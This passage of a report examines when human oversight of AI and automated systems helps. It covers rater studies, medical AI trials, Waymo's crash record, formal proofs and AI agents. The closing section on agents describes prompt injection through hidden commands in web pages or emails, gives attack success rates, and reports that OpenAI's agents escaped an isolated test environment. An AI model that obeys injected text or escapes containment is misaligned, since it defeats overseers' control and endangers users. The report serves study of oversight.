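If people decide everything, the system gets all of the opportunity and all of the risk, so its accuracy is 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%. If it always followed whichever side was right, it would get the opportunity without the risk, and its accuracy would be 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Most real systems fall between the two.

The formula shows why a person who is slightly less accurate than the AI may still be worth keeping. Two equally accurate sources can help each other only if they fail on different cases. People also added more than a second AI would have. Always choosing the better answer from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have given 74.9% accuracy on the test questions, against 78% or 79% for either model paired with people.

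People can't improve on an AI's accuracy by more than its error rate, however, and Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that were hard for AI, dropping any on which a screening model scored 70% or more. On a task where the AI is right 98% of the time, even a perfect supervisor could add only two percentage points. Rapid progress in AI therefore leaves people less to correct on any given task, though they may then move on to harder ones.

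### Why confidence scores failed to find the right cases

Shi and colleagues tested a system that lets the AI answer when it is confident and asks a person when it isn't. Across 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure, rescaling method and pairing of people with a model, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. This was despite choosing, for each combination, the routing rule that had done best on the test questions, which makes the method look better than it is.

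One problem is that a model's confidence scores can be well calibrated, meaning that they match its accuracy, without showing which questions to hand to a person. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Claude Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%, where chance would give 50%. Rescaling the scores made them better calibrated but not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

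Second, a low score indicates at most that the AI is likely to be wrong, not that a person would be right. People also failed on nearly two thirds of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. Sending people those questions does no harm, but an imperfect score also sends them many questions that the AI got right, and people got about a quarter of those wrong. The routing methods that let people correct more of the AI's errors also replaced more of its correct answers.

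The most valuable corrections are the hardest to get, because if people review only the cases where an AI's confidence is low, they never see the ones where it is confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues found that two quite different methods of routing cases to people missed many of the same corrections in tests of deception, where a safety team would most want a second opinion.

### Why help from AI reduced the corrections

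The people in those comparisons worked without help. Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw an AI's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, the AI split a question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

With the list of answers, people's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. It rose by 7.3 points on the questions Claude Sonnet had got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it had got wrong. The share of all questions that people got right and Claude Sonnet got wrong therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. As a result, even a system that always chose correctly between the person's answer and Claude Sonnet's would have reached only about 72% accuracy instead of 78%.

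People are useful to an AI system because they make different mistakes than it does, but the help made the two sets of mistakes more similar. Often the list included the right answer, but the AI's hidden ranking placed a wrong one above it. In one of the deception tests, only 11% of raters who chose a listed answer in such cases picked the right one.

The other method also raised overall accuracy, to 64.5%, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. On questions about cultural knowledge, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Both kinds of help also made raters worse at recognising unsafe robot plans. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the split questions.

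These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because Shi and colleagues recruited the groups separately, and the groups may have differed. The models in the comparison could also search the web on two of the test sets, while the assistants could not. On one of those sets, which tested factual questions, the list of answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps largely because of bad advice. On a test about bias, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

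### When combining worked

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from an overlapping team, found almost no gain from combining people with AI. It used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The best combination answered 69.3% of 952 test questions correctly, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four questions.

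Most of this follows from how often people and the AI were right. People alone were right only 49.9% of the time. The opportunity was 8.9%, which implies a risk of about 28%, so the routing rules had to pick out each useful correction from among about three harmful ones. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The rules therefore left 93% to 99% of the questions to the AI, which was sensible.

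Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts, which failed completely on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced sub-questions about gardening, so the raters never had to judge whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The study was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points. It also gave expert-level science questions to ordinary online workers, and there might have been more room for gains with specialists.

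Google DeepMind had better results with fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI that searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

| | People alone | AI alone | People and AI combined |
|---|---|---|---|
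| Xu and colleagues, mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, safety-related questions | 62.5% | 65.3% | No gain on average |
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% when people saw evidence |

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people produced about 30 more correct answers, which accounts for the 1.6 percentage points by which the combination beat the AI alone.

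Jain and colleagues then asked what help people should get with the difficult sentences, giving nine groups different parts of the AI's output and a tenth group nothing. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to agree with the verdict, so they did very well when it was right and significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected had evidence to check. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and they did no worse than unaided raters on sentences it had misjudged.

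With this evidence and more raters per sentence, the combination reached 91.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off as one of the few that worked best on the same sentences, although a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone. The raters had also had more practice by then. In a later round, the average accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combination reached 90.3% without evidence. Evidence no longer improved the practised raters' accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

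Three things favoured fact-checking. People were only 7 points behind the AI, compared with 19 in the study by Xu and colleagues, and they could look things up. Most importantly, the AI's errors were concentrated among its low-confidence answers, so the cut-off sent people mostly cases where they had an advantage. A designer could check all of this on a few hundred cases before deciding whether to involve a person.

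### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Medicine has the best trials, though few of them compare doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), finds only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors without AI scored 74%. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

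So the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that was much better at diagnosis. The trial fits the pattern of the hotel reviews, and it would be hard to argue from it that the doctors made GPT-4 safer. But whoever wrote the cases had already done part of a doctor's work by deciding which facts to include.

Margondai and colleagues describe an even larger gap. On 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The gap is misleading, they explain, because the journal picks unusually hard cases, the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, and the company behind the system ran the test.

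AI has helped doctors more in finding abnormalities on images. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI that marked suspicious growths raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Much of the increase in the trial with the larger gain came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer. Margondai and colleagues also cite a later trial, under more ordinary conditions, that found no benefit from the same kind of AI.

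Software that marks growths on a screen cannot carry out a colonoscopy, so these trials have no AI working alone to compare with and cannot show complementarity. In such jobs the useful question is whether the AI improves the doctor's performance, so an average of +0.64 or +0.53 is more relevant than −0.23.

### The Swedish screening trial

The largest trial of people working with AI in cancer screening is MASAI, in Sweden. The trial used an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results, and The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the raw counts.

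| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers, found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common, and Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the AI arrangement narrowly met this limit. Fewer of its interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89) or large or advanced enough to be stage T2 or above (38 against 48), but these numbers are small and the trial was not designed to test these differences.

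The rise in the share of cancers found, from 73.8% to 80.5%, needs careful interpretation. Most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. In total, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group 355, although the women were assigned at random and about the same number in each group should have had the disease. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light after the follow-up ended, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed anyone, and chance may account for some of the gap.

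An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could settle whether the additional cancers were overdiagnosed. If AI only found them earlier, the other group's total should catch up, but if they were harmless, the gap would remain.

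MASAI does not show whether radiologists and AI together make fewer errors than the AI alone, because no group of women had their scans read only by AI. Gommers told reporters that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. That is true, but the trial is not evidence against replacing them either. It also involved only one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

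*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* hints at what the radiologists contribute. It compares the scores that two versions of the software gave to cancers screening had already found. The version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of them. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would still have read the other 12.9%, but a system that cleared every scan below the top score would have missed them. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so fewer cancers now depend on that radiologist to catch them. A cautious programme would let the AI clear only the very lowest scores.

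Other trials have given the AI different roles. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. Three readers did better than two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This design saves the radiologists no reading time, but it keeps their judgement independent, unlike that of the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues.

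*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, December 2026) describes a trial in which AI picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The AI decides who gets more attention, and nobody has to accept or reject its diagnosis. The comparison shows that MRI helps the women the AI selects. To show that the AI selects well, researchers would also have to offer MRI to women chosen another way, such as by age or breast density.

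### What laboratory tasks leave out

AI errors are common in experiments but rare in most real supervision. Claude Sonnet was wrong on one question in three, so the raters had good reason to stay alert. In MASAI, screening found cancer in about six women in a thousand. If an eighth of those cancers have low AI scores, a radiologist reading low-scored scans will see cancer in fewer than one per thousand. People are bad at watching for rare events, so laboratory results probably overstate how many of an AI's errors a supervisor would catch.

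Experiments may also understate what people contribute, because they usually give people and AI the same information, whereas outside the experiment people can know things the AI doesn't. Shi and colleagues included only questions that people and models could answer from the same material, so that the scores would be comparable. A doctor at work can notice that a patient hesitates, ask another question or telephone the previous hospital, and the patient with Shneiderman's pain pump knows how much it hurts.

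Very few experiments last long enough to show what people learn. A session of thirty questions is less than a morning's work for a radiologist. DeepMind's raters became much better with practice, which made some of the help useless and some of it harmful. The Polish colonoscopists did worse without AI after working with it for a few months. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. An organisation that measures opportunity and risk when it installs a system will therefore have to measure them again later.

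It would also have to decide how serious each kind of error is, since laboratory scores usually count all errors equally. Using people's answers throughout would have lowered the accuracy of Shi and colleagues' system from 65.3% to 62.5%. But if the cases that people corrected were twice as serious as the ones they spoiled, the corrections would count for 25.4 points and the spoiled cases for 15.5, so using people's answers would do less harm despite the lower accuracy. If the spoiled cases were twice as serious instead, the case for removing the person would be stronger than it is on accuracy alone.

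## Where has removing the operator worked, and what did it take?

The strongest evidence that removing the operator can make a system safer comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google. It runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis, which now has a long enough record to compare with human drivers. The cars are level 4, with nobody at the wheel, unlike the partly automated Tesla in Florida. They have to deal with whatever happens on the road, whereas AI systems in the laboratory answer questions that researchers have picked for them.

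### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
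| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury-crash count to allow for the roughly 32% not reported to the police. It counts every crash, whoever caused it. The improvement is smallest in rear-end collisions, probably because careful driving can't stop the driver behind from running into the car.

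The estimated reduction in serious crashes is less precise because there were only 3 of them. By the method Waymo uses for its 95% confidence intervals, 3 crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is much narrower, about 79% to 85%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. But it publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the work, and its methods come from peer-reviewed papers.

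### An independent count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the claim in a different way. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts with their driverless cars, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes and set aside the 78% in which they judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police.

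That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's cars crashed about 68% less often. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two analyses use very different human rates, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS analysis and 3.77 in Waymo's.

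The IIHS sample is too small to show whether Waymo's cars are safer for cyclists. The cars hit or were hit by only three cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The evidence that they are safer comes from Waymo's own, larger comparison. IIHS also had to take the mileage from Waymo, since no other company publishes enough to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage. The mix fits Waymo's results, but it can't show whether crashes have become rarer.

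Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes than expected in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics object to Waymo comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Braking may account for part of the result, but Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which would have had modern safety equipment. Emergency braking also mainly prevents a car from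 hitting the one in front, so it can hardly explain a 96% reduction at intersections.

Teoh and colleagues raise the better objection that a fleet is not safe merely because it crashes less often than average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. Its lower crash rate does show, however, that replacing those drivers with this fleet on these streets would prevent many injuries.

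### How many miles would prove it?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. If a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). By the usual 95% standard, a rate is implausibly high if that chance is below 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the death rate after *n* miles without a death is about 3/n.

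If human drivers average one death per 100 million miles, as a round figure, a driverless fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise concludes that proving driverless cars have a lower death rate will take hundreds of millions more miles.

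The IIHS sample included no fatal crash in 50 million miles. That puts the upper limit on the fleet's death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, six times the rate of roughly 1 for human drivers. On the same kinds of streets, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had no fatal crash over that distance about one time in three.

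Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately and counts them together with serious injuries. Judging more common types of crash takes far fewer miles. The last column of the table assumes four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet drove in early 2026.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
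| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About 3.5 weeks |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million | About 75 weeks |

Every fleet has some injury crashes, so in practice the first row takes longer. Researchers can still compare injury rates within weeks, while comparing death rates takes years. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely but not certain, because a rare fault could cause mostly fatal crashes.

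Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software, and an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles would not reveal. If every update restarted the count, no company could prove anything about deaths, because none would leave its software unchanged for 75 weeks. Waymo pools the miles from all versions and points out that dividing them would make each sample too small. Pooling is reasonable as long as each version preserves what made the previous one safe. A company can check this with simulations and repeated tests before release, then track common types of crash for the first few weeks afterwards.

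### Freeways, school buses and a blackout

Phil Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down rare situations, according to Infobae. Most of Waymo's troubles in 2025 and 2026 involved such situations.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 but paused all freeway service in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled the fleet after 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Such a recall is usually a software update. Service resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

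Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars again entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes three days later, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless cars there an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

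None of the 11 cars hit anyone. No one could have predicted the problem from the crash comparisons, because both Waymo and IIHS left freeways out. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis found that Waymo's crashes per mile were falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026), so the fleet was becoming safer on average while it kept failing in one situation.

A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May a Waymo car stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once they had passed, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Shneiderman had cited police hand signals as a reason for full human control. The collision supports his concern, though one case doesn't prove that a machine can't learn to follow hand signals, and Waymo has since updated the software.

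Waymo's record with school buses shows how hard it is to know whether a repair has worked. American drivers must stop for a bus that is flashing its red lights. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software in late 2025, but most of the violations that federal regulators have examined happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026 the regulators began investigating whether the repair was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

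Regulators are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, and that the child had minor injuries.

Some harm does not appear in crash figures. In December 2025 a fire at a substation put out San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many of its cars stopped and did not move on. According to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site relaying a Fast Company investigation, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day. One blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to move about 60 by hand. The outage would have disrupted human drivers too, but they would not all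 have waited for help from the same office.

### The people who answer the cars' questions

When a Waymo car meets something confusing, it can send a question to the company's remote assistance service, where an employee advises it. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these employees do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that the software may reject their advice. About 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a US team that handles crashes and emergencies could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

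With so few people for so many cars, nobody can supervise each drive, so the cars fit this report's definition of full automation most of the time. When a car acts on a remote assistant's answer, that decision is not fully automatic. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to say. It also found that half of Waymo's remote assistants work abroad, where they need only a local driving licence.

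A person's help can make things worse. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while it was loading students, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had been right to stop and had the authority to reject the assistant's answer, but didn't. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a count of violations alone does not show that Waymo's cars behave worse than people do.

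### What Cruise did after its accident

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side. The car was supposed to clear the road after that kind of collision, so it pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. A human driver would have known that someone might be under the car and stayed still.

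Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. When they met California's regulators, they played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging. The department said later that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video and rely on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection had interfered. Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator also left out the dragging.

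On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company soon stopped driverless service everywhere. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal regulator and admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. A background paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver.

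Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so nobody can say whether its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged from accounts of its crashes that the car was or may have been the main cause in 9 of 41, against 10 of 64 for Waymo. That difference is too small to have closed a company. Cruise lost its permits largely because regulators depend on what companies tell them and could no longer believe Cruise. Even a fleet whose crash rate shows that it is safe is not trustworthy unless its operator reports honestly.

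### A diagnosis without a doctor

Some medical devices also make decisions without a doctor. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can eventually lead to blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, but many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, the first system to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. A clinic assistant photographs the eyes, and the software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

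In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the AI system's results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
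| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients whose images it could read | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | none |

About a quarter of the patients had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, the software would miss about 31 of the 242 who had it and refer about 70 of the 758 who did not. The software is far from perfect, and the interval for its detection rate extends below the target, but it is a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise have had no examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young patients to an AI examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared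 with 22% of the usual-referral group.

The FDA authorised the device only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with a particular camera. It excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, because they need a specialist anyway. The software checks for one disease and would not detect glaucoma. Its maker also accepted legal liability for the diagnosis, so that a family doctor is not responsible for a judgement the software made alone.

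Two competing eye systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, received US clearance in 2020 and 2022. The newest example is Vara's certificate for clearing normal mammograms. This is a harder case than the eye test because cancer is so rare in screening that a trial needs many thousands of women. The eye trial also tested the software alone, unlike the largest study behind Vara's certificate.

### Proofs that a computer checks

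Mathematics is the clearest case for leaving people out of a decision. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof as a series of formal steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a short list of accepted axioms. The kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step, whether a professor or a language model wrote it, so a model can fail a thousand times without a wrong proof being accepted.

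No person needs to check the reasoning in such a proof, because checking a formal proof is mechanical. A radiologist who doubts an AI's verdict, by contrast, has to form a fallible opinion about the same scan. The kernel could still contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to study, and other programs can check the same proof. An author could also add an axiom that assumes what the proof is meant to show, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

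The kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and in January 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved number 728 with a proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the proof into ordinary mathematics. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b is somewhat larger than n, where the factorial n! means 1 × 2 × … × n.

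If someone entered only those conditions, an AI could set a equal to n. Both expressions would then become n! × b!, so the first would divide the second, and any large enough b would solve the problem. The kernel would rightly accept this proof, though it shows nothing of interest. The theorem that the AI systems actually proved rules out this trick by requiring a and b to lie between fixed fractions of n, and the excess a + b − n to lie between two multiples of the logarithm of n.

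Erdős's problem was loosely worded, so mathematicians first had to work out what he must have meant. This is far less work than checking a long proof line by line, because the statement is only a few lines long, but it needs someone who understands the question. The same applies to formal proofs about software. The kernel can check that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything that could go wrong.

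### What the successes have in common

All of these systems work within a bounded operating domain. The eye device accepts one kind of photograph from one kind of patient, and Lean accepts only statements in its own language. In Northern California, Waymo drives within a map that the state has approved. A map is a weaker boundary than the other two, since police officers, power cuts and new traffic cones can still appear inside it. When a company extends the domain, it needs new evidence, because safe miles on city streets prove little about freeways.

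People must also be able to measure whether the system succeeds, and soon enough to act on the result. The kernel gives a result in seconds or minutes. Injury crashes accumulate within weeks, but calculating their rate requires companies to publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but the institute thinks federal data on such cars needs to improve before the fleets grow much larger.

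The system needs a safe way to stop, and this is where the three differ most. A rejected proof harms nobody, and a patient whose photograph is unreadable goes to a specialist. Stopping a car can cause harm. Cruise's car hurt the woman further by pulling over, and Waymo's cars blocked an ambulance by standing still. An airliner in flight can't stop at all, which is a good reason to be slower to remove its pilots.

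Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the design and monitor the results. The maker of the eye device took on liability, and mathematicians check what a theorem states. The rules California adopted for driverless cars in 2026 set standards for remote staff, require more data and let officials order cars out of an emergency area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These people work before and after each decision, so they don't have to stay alert for a rare failure, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

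A regulator can check all four conditions before the operator is removed, which makes them more useful than a later judgment that there was too much automation. Applied to Waymo, they would have given different results for city streets and for freeways, where the company itself described its driverless mileage as limited.

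## Can AI agents be relied on to act without a person?

An AI agent can take a series of actions, whereas eye-screening software gives one result from its photographs and stops. The agent combines a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal that can run any command. Someone gives it a goal, the model picks an action, and ordinary software carries it out. The outcome is added to the text the model uses to pick its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is done or when its time or budget runs out. The agent is fully automated if nobody approves its actions along the way or can intervene quickly enough.

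### Why the operating domain is hard to bound

Waymo's cars, the eye test and the proof checker all work within limits that people set in advance. Such limits are much harder to set for an AI agent. Its tools are general, so a terminal that lets it test a program also lets it delete one. Its actions also change the situations it faces next, and after fifty steps it may be in one that no tester anticipated.

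An agent also reads text that strangers wrote, and language models do not reliably distinguish information from instructions. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in a web page or an email, which is known as prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tests how well models resist these attacks. In its December 2026 results, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

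The limits around an agent are usually software, and many agents are good at changing software. A Waymo car cannot redraw its map, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment that the company had tested beforehand.

### Right on average, right every time

In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best AI models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The same five models averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

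Two models with the same average accuracy of 97% can make very different kinds of mistakes. One might always miss the same three questions in every hundred and get the other 97 right ten times in a row. Another might have a 3% chance of missing any question on any try, so it would get only about 74% of the questions right ten times in a row. Testing would reveal which questions the first model misses, and a buyer could leave those cases to people. That wouldn't work for the second model, because its mistakes could occur on any question.

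Real models also share blind spots. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, ran eight models three times each on 2,876 items. All eight failed every run on 16% of the items, and on 62% of the counting items. If failures were independent, and each attempt had as much as an 80% chance of failing, all 24 attempts would have failed on fewer than one item in 200. Trying again or asking a different company's model is little use for such items.

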